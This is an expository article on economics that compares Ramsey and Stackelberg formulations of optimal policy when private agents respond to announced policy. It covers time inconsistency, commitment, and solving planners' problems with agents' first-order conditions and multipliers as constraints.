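# Ramsey and Stackelberg Formulations of Optimal Policy When Private Agents Respond to the Announced Policy

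## Choosing policy for people who respond to it

When a government announces a tax, a rate of money growth or a regulation, the people it affects adjust in their own interest, so to choose well the government has to work out their response first. Economists set up this problem in two ways. In the *Ramsey formulation*, a planner commits at the start to a whole policy path, and many households and firms respond through a *competitive equilibrium*, in which every agent optimises taking prices as given and all markets clear. In the *Stackelberg formulation*, a leader chooses its best action, taking into account the follower's best response, under a stated order of moves and information structure (what each party knows when it chooses). The formulations are named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who wrote on taxation in 1927, and Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German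 economist who wrote on competition between firms in 1934.

Most of the basic ideas already appear in the case of one worker and one tax.

### A tax on effort

A worker chooses an amount of effort $x$. Each unit of effort earns 1, of which the government takes a share $t$, and effort costs the worker $x^2/2$ in fatigue. The worker therefore maximises

$$(1-t)x - \frac{x^2}{2}.$$

A little more effort adds $1-t$ of take-home pay per unit and costs $x$ per unit, so the worker stops where the two are equal, at $x = 1-t$. This equation is the worker's *first-order condition*, meaning that a small change in effort would bring no gain. Since it gives the best choice for every tax rate, it is also the worker's *best response*. The government is called the *leader* because it sets the tax first, and the worker is called the *follower* because they observe the tax and respond to it.

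Suppose the government wants only to maximize revenue, $tx$, and treats the worker's current effort, $x$, as fixed. If $x$ is positive, revenue seems to rise with every increase in the tax, so the government sets $t = 1$. The worker now keeps nothing and stops working, so the government collects nothing. Repeating the same reasoning doesn't help the government correct its mistake, because when $x = 0$ every tax rate appears equally good.

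A government that anticipates the worker's response substitutes $1-t$ for effort $x$ and maximises revenue, $t(1-t)$. The derivative, $1-2t$, is zero at $t = 1/2$. Effort is then $1/2$, revenue is $1/4$, and the worker's payoff is $1/8$.

Substitution works here because anyone can solve the worker's condition for $x$. In a model with many agents and many dates that is often impractical, so economists leave the condition as it stands and impose it on the government as a constraint. For the worker's tax, the resulting expression (a Lagrangian) is

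$$L = tx + m(1 - t - x),$$

where $m$ is the *multiplier* on the constraint. The government now proceeds as if it chose $t$ and $x$ together, and sets each derivative to zero:

$$x - m = 0, \qquad t - m = 0, \qquad 1 - t - x = 0.$$

The solution is $t = x = m = 1/2$. Substitution gave the same tax and effort but not $m$, which measures the rate at which the objective improves as the constraint is loosened. If the worker supplied a little more effort at every tax rate, so that $x = 1 - t + e$, the best tax would be $(1+e)/2$ and revenue would be $(1+e)^2/4$, which grows at a rate of $1/2$ when $e$ is zero. With $e = 0.01$, revenue rises from 0.25 to about 0.255.

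The multiplier $m$ also shows where the naive government goes wrong. In the condition $x - m = 0$, $x$ is the revenue gained from existing effort when the tax rises slightly, and $m$ is the revenue lost because people reduce their effort. A government that ignores this response in effect sets $m$ to zero, so raising the tax always appears to increase revenue. Dynamic policy problems use the same construction, with constraints and multipliers for every date.

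### When the effort comes first

If only the order of moves changes, so that the worker supplies effort before the government sets the tax, the tax can no longer affect effort. The government is now correct to treat $x$ as fixed, which it was not before, and for any positive $x$ it collects the most revenue at $t = 1$. But the worker foresees that the government will take everything and supplies no effort, so revenue and the worker's gain are both zero.

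If the government promised a tax of $1/2$ and the worker believed it, effort would be $1/2$. The government could then collect $1/4$ by keeping its word or $1/2$ by breaking it. If it broke its word, the worker would lose $1/8$, the cost of the effort. So the promise alone does not help. The government lacks *commitment*, the ability to bind its later choices to an earlier announcement. Both parties do better with commitment than without it.

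The promised tax is also not *time consistent*. A plan is time consistent if it is optimal at the start and still optimal when the policymaker can choose again later. A tax of $1/2$ is optimal before the worker acts but not afterward, even though nobody has learned anything new and nobody's tastes have changed.

It would be easy to blame all this on a greedy government, but a benevolent one runs into the same trouble. Take many identical households in place of the single worker, and let the government spend the revenue on a public good that is worth 2 to them for each unit spent. The government maximises the households' own welfare, which is, per household,

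$$(1-t)x - \frac{x^2}{2} + 2tx.$$

Each household is one among many and takes public spending as given, so its effort is still $1-t$. The best tax to commit to is now $1/3$, which gives welfare of $2/3$, compared with $1/2$ under no tax. But once the effort is sunk, every unit that the government moves from private to public use raises welfare by 1. The government therefore taxes everything, the households foresee this and make no effort, and welfare falls to zero. The households would themselves vote for the full tax after the fact, even though a law forbidding it would have made them better off.

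### Ramsey's taxes and Stackelberg's firms

The economist A. C. Pigou asked Ramsey which taxes on goods would raise a given revenue with the smallest loss of utility, given that such taxes distort what people buy. Stiglitz's *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation* describes the answer as reducing the consumption of every good in the same proportion, measured along demand curves that leave out the effect of lost income. Ramsey established this for small revenues and for quadratic utility. In the simplest case, it means high tax rates on goods whose demand or supply hardly reacts to price, since taxing them distorts little. Pigou put the result in his 1928 textbook, but it had limited influence on public finance until Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees built on it in 1971.

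Effort that a worker has already supplied cannot respond at all to its price, so a government that applied Ramsey's rule afresh at that point would put the whole tax on it. The rule therefore implies the problem with promises, which went unnoticed because Ramsey's model has a single date.

Stackelberg studied a market with two sellers, one of which sets its output first. Suppose that the price is 1 minus total output and that production costs nothing. The follower's best response to an output of $q$ is $(1-q)/2$. A leader that anticipates this produces $1/2$, the follower produces $1/4$, and the leader earns $1/8$. Once the follower's output was settled, the leader could raise its profit slightly, to $9/64$, by cutting its own output to $3/8$. But a follower who expected that revision would have produced more, so the leader benefits from moving first only if it cannot revise its output.

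Control theorists extended the idea to games that unfold over time, and Basar and Olsder (1980) date its arrival in their field to papers from 1972 and 1973. One of these, *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games* (Simaan and Cruz, 1973), examined leaders and followers whose choices depend on the current state of the game as well as on time. Simaan and Cruz found that the leader's best strategy violates Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from whatever point the plan has reached. The best strategy to announce before the game begins is not the best from any later starting time. Marwan Simaan was a doctoral student at the time, and his adviser, Jose Cruz, at first doubted the result, according to Simaan's recollection in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, a history of the period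 by Chatelain and Ralf (2020).

Only the leader may come to regret the original plan. Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, explained that the follower solves an ordinary minimisation problem and has no reason to depart from its solution as long as the leader keeps to the announced strategy. The leader, if allowed to change strategy midway, will do so whenever a new plan lowers the remaining cost. Cruz also suggested that the Stackelberg approach suited an economic stabilisation problem that Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott had presented at a conference in 1973, with the government as one player and the competitive private sector as the other.

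### The claim of 1977 and its reversal

Economists mostly learned of the problem from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which presented it in a much more drastic form. Optimal control is the mathematical theory of steering a system through time. At each date the controller picks the best action given the current state, and expects to do the same later. Many economists wanted to use it to set monetary and fiscal policy. Kydland and Prescott objected that the theory fits systems whose present behaviour depends only on the current state and on policy up to now, whereas people also act on the policy they expect in future.

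Their proof needs two periods. Write $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for policy in each period, $x_1$ and $x_2$ for what agents do, $X_1$ and $X_2$ for the functions that describe how agents respond, and $S$ for the social objective. A government that picks $\pi_2$ when the second period arrives takes $x_1$ as given. A government that picks it at the start has one more term in its first-order condition:

$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

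This term is the effect of later policy on earlier behaviour, multiplied by the value of that behaviour. In the worker's case it is $-t$, because each extra point of expected tax removes a point of effort, which the government values at $t$. Kydland and Prescott called the policy that omits this term "consistent"; a government arrives at it by choosing afresh each period. They concluded that the consistent policy is in general worse than the optimal one.

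One of their examples is a flood plain. If the government would never build flood defences there, sensible people would not build houses on it. But people know that the government will protect the plain once enough houses stand on it, so they build, and the government then puts up dams and levees. Another example is patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it, but few people would recommend this because they can see that it would discourage future inventions. In monetary policy, the same logic leads to high inflation with no reduction in unemployment, because the public comes to expect the inflation that a central bank would be tempted to create.

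They concluded from this that control theory cannot be "made applicable to economic planning" if people have rational expectations (forecasts that are right on average). According to a footnote, they had set out to demonstrate the opposite and changed their minds largely because of criticism from Christopher Sims. The background paper for the Nobel Prize they shared in 2004 treats the time consistency problem as the article's key insight. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, found it surprising that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where neither a despot nor conflicting goals can explain it.

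A year later Calvo (1978), in *On the Time Consistency of Optimal Policy in a Monetary Economy*, showed that when every available tax is distortionary and people have perfect foresight, optimal monetary policy must be time-inconsistent. This holds even though the government in his model seeks only to maximise the welfare of the representative individual, with "not a shade of malevolence or dishonesty". He added that the inconsistency disappears if a government optimises once and must then keep to the policy it chose.

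That observation is half of the answer to the 1977 claim, and the other half is a method of computation that Kydland and Prescott themselves supplied in *Dynamic Optimal Taxation* (1980). Standard control theory tracks the best value attainable from each state of the economy. Their method also tracks the set of policies still open to a government that must respect the expectations it created. Kydland and Prescott state the principle in a footnote to *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations*, also from 1980, where they write that Bellman's condition holds again if policy must "rationalize past decisions of private agents". In the worker's tax example, suppose that after the worker has supplied effort $x$, the government may choose only the tax that would have made $x$ the worker's best response, which is $1-x$. If effort is $1/2$, the government has to choose a tax of $1/2$, as it originally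 planned.

Lars Ljungqvist and Thomas Sargent judge in their 2012 textbook, as quoted by Chatelain and Ralf, that later work has overturned Prescott's pessimism about control theory, and they credit the 1980 article with helping to dispel it. They seem right about the sweeping sentence of 1977, but the narrower argument still stands, because a government that does what is best given the current situation will generally fail to follow the best plan. The newer method assumes commitment and works out what to promise, without giving anyone a reason to keep the promise. Kydland and Prescott themselves saw "little hope of the optimal plan being implemented".

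Chatelain and Ralf argue that Kydland and Prescott's 1980 article also relabelled the dynamic Stackelberg game as Ramsey's problem, after a static model of taxation. Part of their evidence is that the same mathematical condition at the starting date produces the inconsistency in Simaan and Cruz, in Calvo and in the 1980 article, yet neither of the later works cites Simaan and Cruz for it. They also quote Kydland and Prescott's remark that Ramsey had found the dynamic problem "considerably more difficult" and essentially assumed it away.

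Chatelain and Ralf argue more broadly that the economists of this school borrowed from control theory whatever favoured fixed rules and neglected the rest. A simpler explanation for the name is that Kydland and Prescott were choosing taxes for a competitive economy, which was Ramsey's subject, and described their work as extending the standard optimal taxation problem to dynamic environments. They could have taken their mathematics from control theory and their economics from optimal taxation. Ramsey's name does imply an assumption that a two-player Stackelberg game doesn't need, which is that there are many followers, each too small to move prices or influence the government by acting alone.

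## Deciding who the followers are and who moves when

Many economists use "Ramsey" and "Stackelberg" as names for the same problem. QuantEcon's online lecture *Time Inconsistency of Ramsey Plans* notes that the Ramsey order of moves is "also called a Stackelberg timing protocol". *The Welfare of Ramsey Optimal Policy Facing Auto-Regressive Shocks* (2020) derives Ramsey policy from a model in which the government leads and the private sector follows. In this usage, Ramsey policy is the *open-loop* Stackelberg solution of the game between them. Open-loop means the government fixes its whole policy path at the start, as a function of time and any outside shocks.

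A reader therefore can't infer a model's assumptions from its name. The most important choice is whether the followers are many price-takers or a few large players. A modeller also has to decide whether the leader shares the followers' objective, whether policy follows a fixed path or responds to the state of the economy, and whether the leader moves first only once or in every period.

### When the two problems coincide

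Miller and Salmon (1985), in *Policy coordination and dynamic games*, pointed out an analogy between an open-loop Stackelberg leader and a government that announces its policy to a market with forward-looking expectations. Dockner and Neck, in *Dynamic Games and Rational-Expectations Models of Macroeconomic Policies*, give conditions under which the two problems are equivalent. Their game is linear-quadratic, meaning the economy follows linear equations and the government and the private sector each minimise a quadratic loss. Both discount the future at the same rate, $r$.

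The simplest version has one state variable, $x$, which changes over time according to

$$\dot x = ax + b_1u_1 + b_2u_2,$$

where $u_1$ is the government's instrument and $u_2$ the private sector's. Suppose that the private sector's cost at each moment is $(qx^2 + u_2^2)/2$, and that it takes the whole path of $u_1$ as given. A little more $u_2$ costs $u_2$ directly and also moves $x$ at the rate $b_2$. The private sector therefore stops where $u_2 = -b_2\lambda$. Here $\lambda$ is its *costate*, the marginal effect of one more unit of $x$ on its future cost. Once the government substitutes this response into the first equation, it faces the system

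$$\dot x = ax - b_2^2\lambda + b_1u_1, \qquad \dot\lambda = -qx + (r-a)\lambda.$$

The follower's costate $\lambda$ becomes a state variable for the leader. History fixes the starting value of $x$, but the starting value of $\lambda$ depends on the policy the private sector expects, so the government in effect chooses it when it announces a path. The government's multiplier on $\lambda$ is therefore zero at the start. It is generally not zero later, and a government that began again would reset it to zero, which is why Dockner and Neck call the policy time-inconsistent.

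A rational-expectations model has the same shape. It contains predetermined variables, whose current values come from the past, and forward-looking variables such as asset prices, which can jump when expectations change. With one of each, $x$ and $v$, and a policy instrument $b$, the model is

$$\dot x = K_{11}x + K_{12}v + L_1b, \qquad \dot v = K_{21}x + K_{22}v + L_2b.$$

Dockner and Neck find that the best policy in a rational-expectations model is the leader's open-loop Stackelberg policy if five conditions hold. The model must have as many forward-looking variables as predetermined ones, the forward-looking variables must be the follower's costates, and the coefficients must be those that the follower's problem generates. The government's objective must also match the leader's, and there must be no other exogenous influences on the economy. They consider the first condition the most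 restrictive because it implies a unique solution, while rational-expectations models often have many.

They find the condition on the coefficients less troublesome, since a modeller can choose the follower's objective to fit. It is still demanding, because in the one-variable game $K_{11}$ is $a$ and $K_{22}$ is $r-a$, so the two must add up to the discount rate $r$. In QuantEcon's version of Calvo's model, put into continuous time, money demand is $M - P = -\alpha\dot P$, where $M$ and $P$ are the logarithms of the money stock and the price level, because people hold less money when they expect inflation. So $\dot P = (P-M)/\alpha$, while the government sets $\dot M$ directly. Here $K_{11}$ is zero and $K_{22}$ is $1/\alpha$, so the equivalence would need $\alpha$ to be exactly $1/r$, and there is no economic reason to expect that. This model starts from a demand equation and has no follower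 minimising a cost, yet economists still solve it as a Ramsey problem and call its timing Stackelberg. The equivalence result gives the conditions under which they can also interpret such a problem as an actual game between two players.

Treating the private sector as one player raises a further difficulty. Dockner and Neck acknowledge that the private sector consists of many small agents who cannot easily act together, but the single follower in their model takes into account the full effect of its choices on $x$. A household in a competitive economy considers only how its choices affect its own position.

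### Small followers and large ones

Cellini and Lambertini (2004), in *Time consistent fiscal policies in a Ramsey economy*, provide a model in which this difference comes down to a single derivative. Each of $N$ identical agents owns capital $k$, which produces output $Ak$. The government taxes output at the rate $\tau$ and spends the revenue on a public good, $G$, that everyone enjoys in full. An agent who consumes $c$ has utility $\ln c + \ln G$, discounts the future at the rate $\rho$, and accumulates capital according to

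$$\dot k = A(1-\tau)k - c.$$

When an agent saves, their future income rises, but so does the tax revenue that pays for the public good. For an agent who takes both effects into account, the costate on capital follows

$$\dot\lambda = \lambda[\rho - A(1-\tau)] - \frac{1}{Nk}.$$

The last term is the derivative of $\ln G$ with respect to the agent's own capital when all agents are alike. An agent who takes the public good as given omits this term. The condition for consumption is $c = 1/\lambda$ in both cases.

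To solve for consumption, multiply the costate equation by $k$, multiply the capital equation by $\lambda$, and add them. The tax rate cancels, and what remains is

$$\frac{d(\lambda k)}{dt} = \rho\lambda k - 1 - \frac{1}{N}.$$

The only solution for $\lambda k$ that does not explode is the constant $(1+1/N)/\rho$, so the agent consumes $\rho k N/(N+1)$. Without the extra derivative, $\lambda k$ is $1/\rho$ and consumption is $\rho k$. A single agent who counts their own effect on the public good therefore consumes half as much as one who ignores it. With two agents, the ratio of the first consumption level to the second is two-thirds, and with 99 it is 99%.

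Cellini and Lambertini call the followers strategic in the version where the government leads, but the consumption rule they use there is $\rho k$, which omits the derivative. They include it only in the version without a government, where agents choose their own contributions to the public good. This affects their main comparison. They conclude that a leading government improves on having no policy whenever there is more than one agent. According to their own formula, however, the gain in each agent's welfare is

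$$\frac{1}{\rho}\left[\ln\frac{(N+1)^2}{2N} - 1\right],$$

which is negative for two or three agents and positive only from four.

Suppose instead that the followers are strategic under both arrangements. The government's best tax is still $\rho/(2A)$, because consumption does not depend on the tax in either case, but the gain from leadership becomes

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\left[\ln\frac{N+1}{2} - \frac{N-1}{N+1}\right].$$

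This is zero for one agent and positive for any larger number, so the conclusion still holds if the followers are as described. The correction also removes a puzzle in Cellini and Lambertini, who found that with one agent, a leading government does worse than the agent alone. The loss arises because their lone follower ignores its own effect on the public good, not because the government introduces strategic interaction, as they argued. A follower who takes this effect into account makes the same choice as a planner who controls everything.

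The return on capital is fixed in this model, so nobody can affect a price. The same kind of derivative appears when followers can affect prices. In QuantEcon's *Stackelberg Plans*, two firms face the price $a_0 - a_1(q_1+q_2)$ and pay a cost to change their output. The following firm values an extra unit of output at its marginal revenue, $a_0 - 2a_1q_1 - a_1q_2$. A price-taking firm would value it at the price, which is higher by $a_1q_1$, because it would ignore the fall in price on everything it already sells. A leader that used the price-taking condition as its constraint would therefore mispredict the follower's response.

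The number of followers needed for the large-population limit to be a good approximation depends on the model, but for some models the rate of convergence is known. For a linear-quadratic game with one leader and $N$ followers, *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Stackelberg Games* (2025) shows that the mean squared gap between the followers' average state and its large-population limit shrinks at least as fast as $1/N$.

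Imposing symmetry too early is a common way to get the derivative wrong. Ortigueira (2004), in *Markov-Perfect Optimal Taxation*, distinguishes a household's own capital, $k$, from the capital of the whole economy, $K$. Wages, the return on capital and the tax rate depend on $K$, which the household cannot influence. He sets $k$ equal to $K$ only after deriving the household's first-order condition. Setting them equal earlier would treat each household as if it controlled $K$, and therefore prices and the tax rate, instead of taking them as given.

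### What the leader wants

Changing the leader's objective does not change the constraints. In the effort example, the worker's response was $1-t$ whether the government wanted to maximise revenue or the households' welfare, but the best tax was $1/2$ for revenue and $1/3$ for welfare. Ramsey planners are usually benevolent, but the leading firm in QuantEcon's duopoly maximises its own profit, and the follower's output affects that profit only through the price. Dockner and Neck give the government and the private sector separate cost functions, which may or may not agree.

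In Cellini and Lambertini's model, everyone values consumption and the public good in the same way, but small agents each consume $\rho k$, while a planner would have them consume $\rho k/2$. Small agents consume more because each ignores how their saving would benefit the others. The follower's first-order condition constrains the leader unless the follower weighs every effect as the leader does, as the single strategic agent does. In that case, the multiplier on the condition is zero.

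Tesfatsion shows in *Time inconsistency of benevolent government* that a benevolent government's plan is consistent only if the consumer, the firm and the government never regret the plans they made at the start, even after carrying them out.

### Fixed paths and rules

*Deterministic Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (2022) finds an open-loop solution by solving two control problems in order. The first gives the follower's best path for any given policy path, and the second gives the leader's best policy path given that response. A *feedback* policy is instead a rule that sets policy at each date using only the current state of the economy.

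This choice changes the first-order conditions of large followers. Suppose that Cellini and Lambertini's economy has one agent, and that the tax is a rule, $\tau(k)$. One more unit of capital then raises after-tax income by

$$A(1-\tau) - Ak\tau'(k),$$

whereas under a fixed path of taxes it raises it by $A(1-\tau)$. If the rule taxes a richer economy more heavily, the agent has a reason to stay poorer. With $N$ agents and a rule based on average capital, the extra term is only $1/N$ as large, and for a continuum it vanishes. Small households still need to forecast the tax, but they don't try to influence it, so the same first-order condition holds under a path and under a rule.

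A plan made at the start can be conveniently written as a formula that looks like a feedback rule but is not one. Sargent and Yang (2024), in *Ramsey Plan for Calvo's Model*, write the committed government's money growth as a linear function of promised inflation. Unlike the capital stock, promised inflation is not a physical condition that the economy inherits, so a government free to choose again would not be bound by it.

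Some authors also distinguish *closed-loop* policies, in which the leader commits at the start to a strategy rather than a path of actions. *Stackelberg stopping games* (2025) separates these from feedback Stackelberg equilibria, in which the follower's action at each date depends on the current state and the leader's latest action.

### Moving first once or in every period

Sargent and Yang solve one model under different timings. People in the model gain from holding money and hold more when they expect prices to fall. The government can make prices fall by withdrawing money, but the taxes this requires distort the economy. Inflation today depends on current and all future money growth, so a promise of low money growth later brings benefits immediately.

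The table below gives the results for their illustrative parameters. The welfare column shows each arrangement's gain over a constant money stock as a percentage of the gain from the full Ramsey plan.

| Timing | Money growth per period | Share of the Ramsey gain |
|---|---|---|
| Government chooses a whole path at the start | −6.4% at first, tending to −11.5% | 100% |
| Government chooses one constant rate at the start | −10% | 97% |
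| A new government chooses in each period | −7.1% | 89% |

A government that chooses only for its own period considers how its money growth affects current inflation but ignores how expectations of that growth affected earlier periods, so it withdraws too little money. The Ramsey planner ends up withdrawing more than it would under the best constant plan. Cohen and Michel, in *How Should Control Theory Be Used by a Time-Consistent Government*, describe a similar paradox in a linear-quadratic game, where in the long term the committed government acts against its own objective so that the private sector will take corrective measures early. In the money-growth example, most of the gain from commitment comes from being able to make a promise, even a constant one, and little comes from varying it over time.

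When the government cannot commit across periods, a model must still specify who moves first within each period. Ortigueira compares two timings in an economy with a continuum of households, where an income tax pays for public spending. If the government sets the tax $\tau$ before households decide how much to consume, their consumption responds to the tax and is given by $C(K,\tau)$. If both choose at the same time, consumption is $C(K)$, and the current government cannot affect it by changing the tax.

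In Ortigueira's benchmark economy, tax rates are half as high when the government and households choose simultaneously as when the government moves first in each period. Giving the government the first move lowers household welfare by the equivalent of 7% of private consumption. A government that moves first sets higher taxes because it can count on households to meet part of a tax increase by consuming less, so the increase reduces investment by less than one for one. Moving first within a period is therefore a poor substitute for Ramsey commitment, because it lets each government influence current behaviour without binding the next government. Ortigueira criticises earlier studies for often assuming one timing or the other without making the choice explicit.

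The order of moves is also separate from the choice between paths and rules. *Time consistent policymaking*, a paper from Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, describes four time-consistent equilibria, in which the policymaker either leads or moves at the same time as the private sector, and strategies are either open-loop or feedback. It argues that work with estimated models, which are usually nonlinear, has to use the open-loop versions. But these may not be well defined when the private sector's instrument, such as the price level, is also a policy target.

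The main formulations differ as follows.

| Formulation | Followers | Constraint block | Leader's objective | Commitment assumed | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | Many price-takers | Private first-order conditions with prices taken as given, budget constraints, market clearing | Usually the households' welfare | Whole policy path, chosen once | Taxes, public debt, money growth |
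| Open-loop Stackelberg game with large players | One or a few players with market weight | Followers' first-order conditions, including their own effects on prices and public goods | Usually the leader's own | Whole path, chosen once | A dominant firm and its rival; a government and a central bank |
| Leader first in every period (feedback Stackelberg) | Small or large | Response to the current state and current policy, given the rule expected later | Shared or its own | Current action only | Successive governments that announce policy before people act |
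| Simultaneous moves in every period (feedback Nash) | Small or large | Response to the current state, given the rule expected now and later | Shared or its own | None | Benchmark for policy without any commitment |

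## Writing and solving the problem with agents' first-order conditions as constraints

Once a modeller has decided who the followers are and who moves when, the rest is a fixed procedure that starts with the followers' problem, because their first-order conditions become the leader's constraints. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 1998) illustrates the procedure with a small economy in which a government taxes all income, spends the revenue on public goods and cannot borrow. The equations below omit the paper's random productivity shocks.

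### From the household's problem to the planner's

Many identical households each supply one unit of labour and own capital $k_t$, a fraction $\delta$ of which wears out every period. A household chooses consumption $c_t$ and the capital it carries forward to maximise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\left[u(c_t)+v(g_t)\right]$$

subject to its budget,

$$c_t+k_{t+1}=(1-\tau_t)(r_tk_t+w_t)+(1-\delta)k_t.$$

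Here $g_t$ is public spending, $\tau_t$ the tax rate, $r_t$ the return on capital and $w_t$ the wage. The discount factor $\beta$, a number below 1, is the weight on next period's utility relative to this period's. The household takes taxes, prices and public spending as given. Saving one more unit costs it $u'(c_t)$ now and yields $1-\delta+(1-\tau_{t+1})r_{t+1}$ units of consumption next period, so it saves up to the point where

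$$u'(c_t)=\beta u'(c_{t+1})\left[1-\delta+(1-\tau_{t+1})r_{t+1}\right].$$

An Euler equation is a first-order condition that links two dates. This one is a *forward-looking constraint*, because consumption today depends on the tax that households expect tomorrow.

The next step is to collect everything else that must hold in a competitive equilibrium. Output is $F(k_t)$. Competition between firms makes the return on capital $F'(k_t)$ and leaves the remaining output as wages. The government's budget is $g_t=\tau_tF(k_t)$, and total spending cannot exceed what the economy has:

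$$c_t+g_t+k_{t+1}=F(k_t)+(1-\delta)k_t.$$

The household's budget follows from the other two equations, so the modeller can drop it. Replacing prices with their formulas and the tax rate with $g_t/F(k_t)$ leaves two equations at each date, the Euler equation and the resource constraint, and three unknowns, $c_t$, $g_t$ and $k_{t+1}$. The planner therefore has one free choice per date, the tax. In *Notes on Ramsey-Optimal Monetary Policy*, Christiano, Motto and Rostagno (2007) count the same way for an economy with one instrument, where there is one fewer private-sector condition than there are variables because no equation yet describes policy.

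Now attach a multiplier to each constraint at each date. Write $R_t=1-\delta+F'(k_t)\left(1-g_t/F(k_t)\right)$ for the after-tax return on saving. The planner's Lagrangian is

$$L=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\Big\{u(c_t)+v(g_t)+m_t\left[\beta u'(c_{t+1})R_{t+1}-u'(c_t)\right]+n_t\left[F(k_t)+(1-\delta)k_t-c_t-g_t-k_{t+1}\right]\Big\}.$$

As with the worker's tax, the planner proceeds as if it chose all the variables itself, since the constraints admit only combinations that households would choose. From period 1 onward, the conditions for consumption, public spending and capital are

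$$u'(c_t)+(m_{t-1}R_t-m_t)u''(c_t)=n_t,$$

$$v'(g_t)=n_t+m_{t-1}u'(c_t)\frac{F'(k_t)}{F(k_t)},$$

$$n_t=\beta n_{t+1}\left[F'(k_{t+1})+1-\delta\right]+\beta m_tu'(c_{t+1})\frac{\partial R_{t+1}}{\partial k_{t+1}}.$$

In the condition for public spending, $v'(g_t)$ is the benefit of one more unit and $n_t$ is the value of the resources it uses. The last term is the harm done by the tax that pays for that unit. Households expected the tax one period earlier and saved less, so the term contains $m_{t-1}$ rather than $m_t$. The multiplier is positive when the planner wants households to save more than they do, as is normal when a tax has lowered the private return on saving below the social return.

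Christiano and colleagues state the general version. Let $x_t$ hold all $N$ variables, let $U$ be the planner's objective in each period, and write the $N-1$ private conditions as $E_tf(x_t,x_{t+1})=0$, where $E_t$ means the expectation given what people know at date $t$. With a row of multipliers $\lambda_t$, the planner's conditions are

$$U_x(x_t)+\lambda_tE_tf_1(x_t,x_{t+1})+\beta^{-1}\lambda_{t-1}f_2(x_{t-1},x_t)=0,$$

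where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the derivatives of $f$ with respect to its first and second arguments. The factor $\beta^{-1}$ appears because the Lagrangian gives last period's constraint the weight $\beta^{t-1}$. (In the tax economy, the $\beta$ inside the Euler equation cancels it.) There are $N$ of these conditions and $N-1$ private ones, which match the $N$ variables and $N-1$ multipliers.

Larger models add equations but follow the same steps. In *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy* (2026), a planner sets the interest rate to maximise a weighted sum of the utilities of several types of household. The constraints include each type's budget constraint and its Euler equations for bonds and for its wider portfolio. They also include equations for wage setting, labour demand, investment, production, market clearing and changes in wealth shares.

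Some constraints do not restrict the planner's choices. Christiano and colleagues study an economy with sticky prices in which the nominal interest rate appears only in the households' Euler equation. The planner's first-order condition for the interest rate then implies that the multiplier on that equation is zero at every date. The planner can therefore choose consumption, hours and inflation without the Euler equation, then use it to find the interest rate consistent with those choices. This works only if the rate can take any value. They leave out the lower bound on interest rates in the hope that it does not bind. If it did bind, the Euler equation would restrict the planner's other choices.

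### Where the multipliers start

The planner's conditions for period 0 contain $m_{-1}$, the multiplier on a saving decision that households made before the plan began. No tax announced now can change that decision, so the Lagrangian has no constraint for it, and $m_{-1}$ is zero. The condition for public spending in period 0 is therefore $v'(g_0)=n_0$. When setting later taxes, the planner accounts for the harm they do to earlier saving, but the period-0 tax does no such harm.

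Initial capital $k_0$ is given by history, so the planner does not differentiate with respect to it. The multiplier on $k_0$ can take whatever value the solution implies, and it measures the marginal value of initial capital. Initial consumption, by contrast, depends on the announced policy, as does the follower's starting costate in Dockner and Neck's game. At the best announcement, a small further change in initial consumption brings no gain.

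Chatelain and Ralf (2018), in *A Simple Algorithm for Solving Ramsey Optimal Policy with Exogenous Forcing Variables*, quote an explanation of this from Bryson and Ho's 1975 textbook on optimal control. When a variable's starting value is free, the modeller has "simply traded one boundary condition" for another, namely that the variable's multiplier starts at zero. A model needs as many boundary conditions as it has variables and multipliers that evolve over time. In the linear-quadratic models that Chatelain and Ralf study, these conditions are as follows.

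| Quantity | At the start | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited state, such as capital | Fixed by history | Stays bounded |
| Multiplier on an inherited state | Free | Discounted value tends to zero |
| Forward-looking variable, such as inflation | Free | Stays bounded |
| Multiplier on a forward-looking variable | Zero | Discounted value tends to zero |
| Outside shock | Fixed by history | Stays bounded |

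An example of monetary policy in *The Welfare of Ramsey Optimal Policy Facing Auto-Regressive Shocks*, with numbers from Jordi Galí's textbook, is simple enough to solve by hand. Firms cannot adjust prices freely, so they take expected inflation into account when they set them. Their first-order condition, in linear form, is

$$\pi_t=\beta\pi_{t+1}+\kappa y_t+s_t,$$

where $\pi_t$ is inflation, $y_t$ is the gap between output and its efficient level, and $s_t$ is a shock to costs. The central bank wants to minimise the discounted sum of $\left(\pi_t^2+\kappa y_t^2/6\right)/2$. Its Lagrangian is

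$$L=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\left\{-\frac12\left(\pi_t^2+\frac{\kappa}{6}y_t^2\right)+m_t\left(\pi_t-\beta\pi_{t+1}-\kappa y_t-s_t\right)\right\},$$

and setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$y_t=-6m_t,\qquad \pi_t=m_t-m_{t-1}.$$

Since $m_{-1}$ is zero, adding up the second equation shows that $m_t$ equals all the inflation since the plan began. The multiplier is a record of how far prices have risen, and the central bank holds output down in proportion to it. Substituting both equations into the firms' condition leaves one equation in $m$, whose stable solution for $\beta=0.99$, $\kappa=0.1275$ and a shock that fades by a fifth each period is

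$$m_t=0.429\,m_{t-1}+0.650\,s_t.$$

If the shock would by itself add one percentage point to inflation, inflation is 0.65 points in period 0 and 0.15 in period 1. From period 2 onward, prices fall slightly until they return to their original level. The central bank promises this fall because firms that expect it raise their prices less today. A planner who set the multiplier back to zero in period 1 would choose inflation of 0.52 instead of 0.15.

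### Recording promises in an extra state

The usual way to solve a long planning problem is Bellman's equation. For a problem with capital as its only state, it would read

$$V(k)=\max\left\{u(c)+v(g)+\beta V(k')\right\},$$

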